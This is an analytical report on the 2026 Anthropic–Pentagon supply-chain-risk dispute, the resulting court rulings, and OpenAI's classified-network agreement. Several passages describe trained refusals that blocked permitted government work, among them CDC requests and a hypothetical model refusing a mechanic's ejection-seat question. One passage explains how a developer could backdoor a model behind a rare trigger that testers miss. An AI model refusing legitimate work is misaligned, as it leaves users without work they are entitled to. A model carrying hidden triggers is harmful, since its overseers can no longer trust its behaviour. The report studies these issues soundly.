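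Michael's most serious charge was that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. He warned on a podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for example by training it to hallucinate on purpose (Fortune, 2026). But Anthropic cannot alter a copy it has already delivered, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Anthropic also argues that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept quiet.

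Refusals that a company trains into a model before delivery are a more realistic problem. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this. Other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so excluding one company does not remove the risk. Michael's other proposal, using several suppliers on identical terms for "redundancy", addresses the risk better.

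### Anthropic's case

Anthropic does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense. But he objected that today's models are not reliable enough, and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians.

The military can reply that it tests its own weapons and knows more than a software company about when one is ready. Hegseth weakened this argument by halving the Pentagon's main testing office and ranking speed above alignment. In missile defense, a human may also be too slow to respond, so an imperfect machine could be safer, although it would not have to be a language model.

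A stronger reply is that models improve quickly, so a ban could outlast the reason for it. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept the offer. A ban that ended once a model passed agreed tests would have fitted Anthropic's reasoning better than an open-ended one.

Anthropic argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, and the labor of combining many records used to protect most people. If an agency bought the location histories of a million phones and an analyst spent an hour on each, the job would take about 500 years of full-time work. A model could quickly list everyone who regularly visits a particular mosque, clinic or union office, and no new law would be needed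 to permit it.

The Pentagon answers that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. But if the law already prohibited everything Anthropic wanted to prohibit, the ban would not have restricted the Pentagon any further. The talks failed over data that is legal to buy, which suggests that the two sides meant different things by "mass surveillance". Trump's June memorandum banned "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. That ban does not cover buying such data with an agency's approval, because the purchase is then both authorized and lawful.

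The Pentagon has a better argument that the ban is too broad. Commercial data can help to find foreign spies, and Anthropic says it supports lawful counterintelligence. A promise never to use Claude on such data about Americans would rule out some of that work along with the abuses. Anthropic could have asked for a narrower ban, such as one on searching the data without a named suspect, but it would then have had to trust the Pentagon's account of each search.

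Trust would have been a problem with any contract wording, because Anthropic would probably have learned of a violation only from a whistleblower or the press. A Council on Foreign Relations article noted that OpenAI's stated remedy for a violation of its own agreement was to terminate the contract. Anthropic could also have terminated its contract, but the copies of Claude already on the Pentagon's networks would have kept running.

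## The court rulings on excluding Anthropic

On March 9, 2026, Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had excluded it under two laws with separate routes for judicial review. A federal district court in California ruled that the designation under the first law was unlawful. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Because the Pentagon needs only one valid designation, it can keep Claude off its systems for now.

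### The two laws

Congress included the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in the defense authorization act for 2011 because it feared that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives similar powers to the heads of other agencies.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
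|---|---|---|
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | A wider range of agencies' information technology |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two acts, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
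| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Process | Consultation with officials, an intelligence risk assessment and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court, under general administrative law | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

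Under the older law, the Pentagon does not have to warn the supplier in advance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California presumed this was because Congress had foreign enemies in mind, who have no constitutional right to due process. The 2018 law formally gives suppliers more protection, but it also covers more kinds of conduct and lets only one court review the decision. Judge Rita Lin in California could therefore strike down the designation made under the older law but had no power over the one made under the 2018 law.

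### The California case

Lin's March 26 injunction blocked the President's order, Hegseth's post on X and the designation under the older law. SiliconANGLE reported that she found no support in that law for the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

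At a July 30 hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a government lawyer accepted that Hegseth had no authority beyond the purchasing steps listed in the law, according to Parloff (2026). That left nobody defending Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, though he had not withdrawn it. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop a company from criticizing the President, the lawyer would not say yes or no.

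On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

#### Retaliation for speech

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

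Lin's best evidence was the four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael justified the designation. Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown in stages, and he listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one of them. Lin read this as direct evidence that the Pentagon was punishing the company for its public statements. She also cited the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts, and noted that both men announced the punishment on social media before officials had done the required analysis.

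The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin thought the government's lawyers had undermined this answer by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what its contract allowed. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk. But the Pentagon could reasonably have more confidence in a supplier that accepted its terms, even if it could never be certain of that supplier.

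#### No chance to respond

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first letting it answer the charges. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". As Lin applied that decision, the government must disclose its unclassified evidence and hear the company's reply before it acts, unless it can show a particular need for speed.

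A hearing could have changed the result. Michael's memorandum warned mainly that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and Anthropic could have explained at once why it had no way to do that.

#### The wrong kind of risk, and a rushed process

Lin held that the older law deals with hidden sabotage and hacking, and that Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. She wrote that "an IT vendor does not become a potential adversary" by asking probing questions or insisting on particular terms.

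The judge found that the Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael supplied it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI in a reorganization, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule. Hegseth also sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the required discussion of less intrusive measures.

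The timing made Lin doubt that the stated reasons were the real ones. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and Hegseth signed the designation the day after that. On March 4 Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were very close to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy it. Lin thought the government would not seek out a company it truly believed might poison its software.

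Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for five agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services and NASA, on a claim about unauthorized sanctions, because Anthropic had not shown that those agencies had made final decisions. But she decided that Anthropic should have a permanent injunction, and refused the government's request to delay it for a week.

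### How the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned

The appeals court had seemed more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 a D.C. Circuit panel of Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a war. Anthropic had estimated that the government's actions together could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

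Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the April order a "resounding victory for military readiness". According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, he argued that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the May 19 hearing, Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

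Katsas wrote the decision of September 25, and Rao joined it.

#### Influence without hostility

Katsas started from the fact, which Anthropic does not dispute, that the company builds restrictions into Claude. It trains the model not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and also trains it on a "constitution", a set of principles about matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. Katsas quoted Amodei's description of this training as giving the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic considers the training a safety measure, but a military customer may see it as building the supplier's judgments into the product.

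Katsas also wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. Finally, he cited the dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered an ongoing military operation overseas. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". Together, these facts gave Hegseth "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covers.

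None of this requires Anthropic to wish the military harm, but the law might, depending on how it defines the risk. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. "Any person" includes a supplier, which shapes a model's design when it trains the model to refuse a task. The refusal also denies the user that function. "Maliciously" applies to only one act on the list. If "manipulate" has a broad, neutral meaning, the definition can fit a company that sincerely thinks its restrictions are right. The law also covers what a supplier may do, so the Pentagon did not have to prove that Anthropic had already done it.

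In the hypothetical Air Force repair depot, Harrow had trained its model, Tern, to avoid the subject of explosives, so Tern refused to answer a mechanic's question about an ejection seat. Harrow meant no harm, but the mechanic lost a function because of how it had trained Tern. On this reading, the Air Force could treat the possibility of a similar refusal in combat as a supply-chain risk. It would still have to find in writing that excluding Harrow was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough.

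This reading is too broad because every frontier AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. The majority distinguished Anthropic by its conduct as a supplier: it had refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, and there had been an argument about a real operation. It is reasonable to think a company that openly objects to certain uses is more likely to train a model that declines them.

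But the evidence for that last step is weak. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government's lawyers repeatedly cited in California, involved the commercial Claude rather than the Claude Gov models that the Pentagon used. The argument over the overseas operation concerned a contract, and a contractual ban doesn't stop a model from working.

#### Speech and due process

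The majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but disagreed about the cause. In an extract published in Reason as *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Pentagon had still given it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI weapons, and excluded Anthropic only when the company rejected "all lawful uses". Katsas did not defend the tone of Hegseth's post, but read it as a complaint about that refusal.

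The timeline is good evidence that the contract dispute caused the Pentagon to drop Anthropic. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal. The dispute explains less well why the punishment spread so far, since a disagreement over military uses does not account for a ban at the Treasury or an order that contractors cut all ties with the company. Lin had to judge those measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 law. This difference explains only part of the disagreement between the two courts, because Lin also found that the Pentagon's own designation was retaliation. The D.C. Circuit majority's account does not fit easily with Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's behavior in the press as a reason for the finding.

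On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly, explained its reasons and then given the company a fair chance to contest them. The 2018 law allows this order of events in urgent cases. Anthropic told the court that it received the written determination only on March 19, ten days after it sued. The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that the company asked the Pentagon to reconsider and had an answer by June 4. A second petition, which the court joined to the first later that month, seems to have challenged that answer.

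Anthropic argued that the claim of urgency made little sense, because the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The Pentagon can reply that it could not replace a model overnight in the middle of a war, and that removing Claude gradually does not make it safe. This mainly explains why the Pentagon needed time to remove Claude, but not why officials couldn't have spent a week of that time hearing Anthropic's side first.

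### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone. She concluded that the 2018 law did not authorize the Pentagon's action because Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Reason notes that she therefore did not need to reach the First Amendment claim.

The structure of the definition supports her conclusion. It lists sabotage, malicious code and data theft before the general phrase "otherwise manipulate". All three are things a supplier does against its customer's interests, usually in secret. Judges often read a general phrase at the end of such a list as covering other acts of the same kind. If "manipulate" included any design choice that limits what a product will do, the three specific acts would add very little, and the law would cover a great deal of ordinary software.

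The history of at least the older law supports the same conclusion. A Senate committee said in 2010 that it was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. On the 2018 law, Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats.

The majority's side also has a good textual argument. When Congress wrote the 2018 law, the older definition already referred to an "adversary" and to acts that "subvert" a system. Congress chose "any person" and "manipulate" instead, and judges normally assume that such changes mean something. The first change clearly widens the group who can pose a risk to include an American company with no foreign ties. It does not affect what that company must be likely to do. The second change might, but "manipulate" is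 an odd word for a restriction that the supplier has disclosed to its customer.

Henderson's reading would not have forced the Pentagon to keep Claude. Lin, who reached a similar result under the older law, stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked. Under either judge's approach, the Pentagon would lose only a special power designed for dangerous suppliers and would have to use its ordinary powers instead.

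The government argued in California that those ordinary powers were not enough, because Anthropic could still reach military systems as a subcontractor. This concern was real, since the military got much of its access to Claude through Palantir's software, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum. Lin also thought existing purchasing rules had ways of dealing with risky subcontractors.

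### What Anthropic could see, change or switch off

Michael's account of Anthropic's technical power over Claude changed within weeks. In his memorandum of March 2, he warned that the company could disable the model or alter its behavior during combat. He also warned of "drift", meaning Claude might get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. In a court declaration on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk in future updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They focused on Michael's other worry, that Anthropic might poison a new version before delivering it.

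Anthropic's evidence came from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They said that once Anthropic hands over a finished model, to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, it cannot read the military's prompts, edit the model or shut it down. The model does not change on its own. Anthropic can offer a newly trained one, but the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

Anthropic's executives had an obvious interest in saying this, but the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems and were well placed to contradict them. The government offered no evidence against their account. It had also ordered an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and did not claim that the audit found any.

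This evidence fits Amodei's statement that he did not know whether Claude was involved in the strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. According to Fox News, the military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the war and says that humans make the final decisions. Neither statement establishes what Claude did before that strike. If Anthropic cannot find this out, it was not in a position to veto the strike.

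Anthropic influences Claude mainly before delivery, when it chooses the training data and principles and decides which requests the model should refuse. To protect itself, the Pentagon relies on testing before each new version goes into use. Cloud companies and the Pentagon give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

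Such tests should catch a model that often refuses military work. They are less certain to catch deliberate poisoning, because a developer could in principle train a model to behave well except when a rare trigger appears in the prompt, and testers cannot try every possible prompt. The government was right that this would be hard to detect. But apart from its argument about trust, it did not show that Anthropic was more likely than another supplier to poison a model.

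The two courts therefore focused mostly on different kinds of influence. Lin considered whether Anthropic might secretly sabotage Claude, and found no way for it to do so after delivery and no reason to expect it to do so before. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic openly builds in. The undisputed evidence that delivered models are fixed and that Anthropic cannot access them is relevant to the concern about sabotage but does not resolve the one about restrictions, because a refusal trained into Claude remains after Anthropic loses all contact with it.

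### What the exclusion bars

The Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law remains in force. It bars the Pentagon from buying from Anthropic, and bars contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor or building Claude into the Pentagon's information systems.

Contractors may still do business with Anthropic that is unrelated to the Pentagon. A shipbuilder could use Claude to plan a cruise liner, for example, but not to write software for a submarine. The limits are less clear when the two kinds of work overlap. If Claude helped write general-purpose code two years ago that is now part of a product the Navy buys, the shipbuilder may not know whether it has to remove the code. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced this problem with "no clear guidance". The rules for the older law exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract, but Lin has struck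 down the designation under that law, and contractors can't assume that the same exemption applies under the other law.

Some contractors may decide it is simplest to give up Claude altogether. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If many stop out of caution, the result will be much of the boycott that Hegseth had no authority to order. Lin's ruling describes an early case outside defense, in which a partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched from Claude to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

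Other agencies can buy Claude, because Hegseth's designation covers only the Pentagon and Lin's ruling prevents the agencies in her case from carrying out the President's order. But they can also stop using Claude for lawful reasons of their own. Under the D.C. Circuit's decision, the head of another agency could use the 2018 law to exclude Anthropic, or any other company whose built-in restrictions might interfere with the agency's work. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain.

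### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings. The Pentagon declined to comment.

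Full-court rehearings are rare, but Anthropic may have a better chance than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive branch, and expects it to rehear this one. The due process question gives the judges a particular reason to rehear the case, since the Hesai decision came only five weeks before the panel ruled against Anthropic. The full court could also adopt Henderson's view of the statute and avoid the constitutional questions.

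The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20, and no decision had become public by early December. If the court grants it, the panel's judgment will ordinarily lapse while the full court considers the case. Even then, Hegseth's designation would keep Claude excluded unless the judges suspended it or struck it down.

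## OpenAI's 2026 agreement for classified networks

On February 27, 2026, hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal included the two principles Anthropic had sought: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI also listed a third "red line", against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

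The full agreement is still secret. OpenAI published a few clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added two sentences on March 2. The government later gave The Intercept a heavily redacted contract document dated February 27.

That document helps clarify the agreement's legal form. Tillipman (2026) complained in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that OpenAI used "agreement", "contract" and "deal" interchangeably without identifying the form. The 2026 agreement turned out to be an amendment to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. The Contract Disputes Act therefore doesn't apply, and in a dispute each side has only the rights it negotiated.

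### What "all lawful purposes" allows

Under the first published clause, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

The first two conditions add no new restrictions, because illegal uses were already prohibited and the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements. The published text doesn't define the protocols. They might add restrictions if they include OpenAI's safety rules, but if they are the Pentagon's own, it can later change any restrictions they contain.

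The Pentagon wanted this wording as a matter of policy, and procurement law did not force OpenAI to accept it. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a contractor can restrict how the government uses its product, and that the limits depend on the type of contract and what the parties negotiate.

The clause matters most when the two sides disagree about the law. Tillipman points out that the government interprets first, and is often the only interpreter at the moment of use, while a contractor's remedy may come months or years later. Government lawyers have taken very broad views of the law before. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, describes how the Bush administration's lawyers approved warrantless mass collection of phone and internet records on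 the basis of the President's constitutional powers. Congress eventually ended the program. While the legal opinion stood, a software supplier bound by an "all lawful purposes" clause would have struggled to object.

OpenAI accepts much of this on principle. Altman said the government should make "the key decisions about society", according to Capacity, and that OpenAI wanted to be involved so it could share its expertise. He expected to work out technical safeguards with the Pentagon over time.

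A contract that only repeats the law also has some value. If the Pentagon broke surveillance law with an ordinary commercial product, the supplier might have no claim of its own. Once the contract incorporates that law, the same violation is also a breach, which gives OpenAI a reason to end the contract. But it gives OpenAI no say over legal uses that the company thinks are wrong.

### The limit on autonomous weapons

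The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" if a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. It also may not use the system to make other high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval under the same rules.

Both limits apply only where another rule already requires human involvement. Astral Codex Ten reported no known statute specifically on autonomous weapons, so the remaining rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate" human judgment. The government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon and situation. OpenAI's clause therefore does not require human control where the Pentagon decides that its own policy doesn't.

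The agreement also cites the directive's requirement for "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before anyone deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. That was already policy too, but it could become an additional restriction if the Pentagon relaxed its testing rules, because the agreement cites the directive's January 25, 2023 version.

OpenAI also argues that its models will run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself (edge deployment). Astral Codex Ten replies that an AI in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can.

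#### A cloud model picks a target for a drone

Suppose a drone sends video to a command post, where software forwards it to an OpenAI model in a classified cloud. The model identifies one truck among forty as a rocket launcher and returns its coordinates. The software sends these to the drone, and a small onboard program flies the drone to the truck and fires. OpenAI would have kept its promise about where the model runs, because the model ran only in the cloud.

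If an officer examines the truck and approves the strike, the clause allows it. The clause is harder to apply when an officer approves an area of desert and a type of target in advance, then leaves the system to find and attack whatever matches. The Pentagon could decide that this was an appropriate level of human judgment. Its policy would then require no further control, and the clause would not apply. The Pentagon could also argue that the program on the drone, rather than OpenAI's model, directed the weapon. It would still have to test the system first.

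OpenAI's public red line is much broader than the clause. It rules out any use of the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", which on an ordinary reading includes the case where an officer approves only the stretch of desert.

OpenAI's model runs in the cloud, so a drone waiting for its answer is useless while an enemy jams the link. This practical limit keeps the model out of weapons built to fight without communications, but it does little to prevent strikes where the link is reliable.

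The other obstacle would be the model itself. When The Intercept asked, the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to prioritize targets for drone strikes. It is not publicly known whether the classified version would do the same.

### The surveillance limits before and after March 2

In the February 28 text, the Pentagon promised that intelligence work involving "private information" would comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and with a list of surveillance laws, orders and directives. It agreed not to use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". It also agreed not to use it for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other laws allow.

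The Pentagon already had to obey all of these laws. One of them, Executive Order 12333, authorizes some surveillance: it permits intelligence agencies to collect communications abroad, and they may pick up Americans' data in the process. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, concluded that the agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance".

The largest gap concerned Americans' data that the government lawfully buys from brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that using AI to analyze huge amounts of this data could amount to mass surveillance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

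The military has bought such data before. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* cites a 2021 investigation by Senator Ron Wyden's office, which found that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had bought Americans' location data without a warrant. When someone on X asked whether OpenAI's contract would let the Pentagon analyze commercial data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this", although the DIA's lawyers had approved its purchases.

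Many of OpenAI's users and some of its staff were unconvinced by the agreement's first text. A boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store chart. Altman admitted that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and went back to Under Secretary Emil Michael to seek better terms.

Under the first sentence they added, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, even if it does so by buying or using "commercially acquired" personal data.

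Of the clauses OpenAI has published, this one is the most likely to forbid something the law allows. On a plain reading, the Pentagon has promised not to use OpenAI's models to track Americans with purchased location data, even though such tracking may be legal.

The objections mostly concern what the wording omits. Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" could negate the prohibition unless the contract defines domestic surveillance or sets procedures for handling information about Americans found during other work. Intelligence agencies have relied for decades on the distinction between intentional and incidental collection. They may not seek Americans' communications in bulk, but they may keep those they obtain "incidentally" while targeting foreigners.

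The first added sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which causes a similar problem. The phrase could reinforce the ban, or it could mean that the agreement allows any surveillance the law permits. Tillipman leans toward the second reading because the rest of the agreement also defines its limits by reference to law.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would call it "surveillance" if a model compiled dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases. He is not a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. However, the published text contains no definition that would contradict him.

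#### A search of purchased location data

In a hypothetical case, a military counterintelligence office buys a month of location records for two million phones around a naval base. It suspects that someone living in a nearby house is a foreign agent, and asks OpenAI's model which phones stopped there. The model lists 300, most of which belong to Americans, such as neighbors and delivery drivers. The office then asks where each owner sleeps, works and worships.

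The February text would probably allow both searches, because the office has a foreign intelligence purpose, bought the records legally, and can argue that a search starting from one suspect's house is not "unconstrained".

The March text makes the second search much harder to defend, since the office is deliberately following 300 people, most of them American, through purchased data. The text applies less clearly to the first search, because the office can argue that it was looking for a foreign agent's contacts, that the Americans appeared incidentally, and that a single lookup is not "tracking" or "monitoring". A determined lawyer might defend the second search in the same way, as a means of eliminating innocent people from the inquiry.

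OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters said that the agreement does not permit bulk, open-ended analysis of Americans' data, according to techyes. Her statement helps clarify what OpenAI thinks it signed, but a definition of such analysis in the contract would help more, because the office in this example would insist that neither search was open-ended.

#### Why the Pentagon agreed to the March wording

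Three days before OpenAI published the new sentences, the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic failed over bulk analysis of commercial data. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new sentences showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place" and blamed Anthropic's "personal vendettas".

The Pentagon may have been willing to give a friendlier company what it had refused Anthropic. It may also have seen that OpenAI's wording gave it more discretion. Tillipman's explanation is closer to the second. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, whereas OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets.

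It is not certain that the new sentences were formally adopted. Axios reported on March 3 that the two sides had not formally signed them, and the contract document released to The Intercept predates them. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines, but he did not quote the March wording.

### Does the agreement exclude the NSA?

OpenAI also announced on March 2 that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services. No law prevents the NSA from using OpenAI's models, so this would be a new restriction on the Pentagon.

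OpenAI did not include the exclusion in the contract language it published. An assurance given during negotiations may not bind anyone. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that a real exclusion would be in the contract rather than in a tweet. Carson did not believe the exclusion existed, because it would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence analysis during the war with Iran.

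OpenAI wrote that serving these agencies would require "a new agreement", while Altman called it "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which sounds easier to arrange. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place. The exclusion therefore seems open to change.

The contract's scope is also uncertain. Mulligan reportedly told a colleague that it does not cover work under Title 50 of the US Code, which generally governs intelligence gathering and covert action. But military intelligence work often falls under Title 10, which governs the armed forces, and can look almost the same as Title 50 work. Nolan notes that the DIA operates under both. Jain thought that excluding Title 50 work would narrow the possible uses without solving the problem.

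Poulson found that OpenAI already had a contract with U.S. Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. Cyber Command supports military operations under Title 10. The counterintelligence office searching phone records might also be part of a military command rather than an intelligence agency, in which case excluding the NSA would not affect it.

### Are OpenAI's limits firmer than Anthropic's?

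OpenAI claimed that its deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". The wording of the February clauses is weaker than that of Anthropic's two bans, which applied even to uses that the law and Pentagon policy allowed. OpenAI's better argument is that a ban is only as effective as its enforcement. OpenAI accused other AI companies of removing technical safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies.

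#### Control of the safety stack

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. It plans to run and update classifiers to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

The newsletter writer thezvi objects in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic had these safeguards too, since classifiers could refuse or flag requests to Claude Gov and Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. But evidence that later emerged in court favors OpenAI on this point, because Anthropic could neither see Claude Gov's risk scores nor use them to block anything. If OpenAI can see and block misuse on a classified network, it can do something Anthropic could not.

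OpenAI has not published the clause that gives it this power, so it is unclear what happens when a classifier blocks a lawful request. Tillipman asks whether the safety stack or "all lawful purposes" would prevail. Hegseth's January memorandum demanded models free from usage policy constraints, which suggests the Pentagon would favor "all lawful purposes".

Altman seemed to expect tolerance from the government more than a guarantee. He told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions". He worried that at least one other company, presumably xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

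In June, Trump told agencies to ensure that no supplier could block an AI system or materially change it without the government's approval. That would clearly cover a classifier update that suddenly stopped analysts from searching purchased data. If the Pentagon applies the order to OpenAI's agreement, the company may need permission to strengthen the safeguards it describes as its own.

The most important uncertainty in the deal is whether OpenAI can block some lawful uses. Astral Codex Ten saw no other way for OpenAI to enforce its red lines, and found it strange that the company had neither made this point central to its case nor published the relevant clause.

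#### Cleared staff and the right to leave

OpenAI's third safeguard is its promise that engineers with security clearances would help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". They could notice things that a contract lawyer in San Francisco would miss, but they would be a small group in an organization of more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. The lawyer Astral Codex Ten consulted was very skeptical that the Pentagon would give these staff a meaningful role in sensitive work.

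OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract". That comparison is too simple, because ordinary federal contractors usually have to keep working and seek money later. A prototype agreement can give the company a stronger right to terminate, but OpenAI has not shown that this one does.

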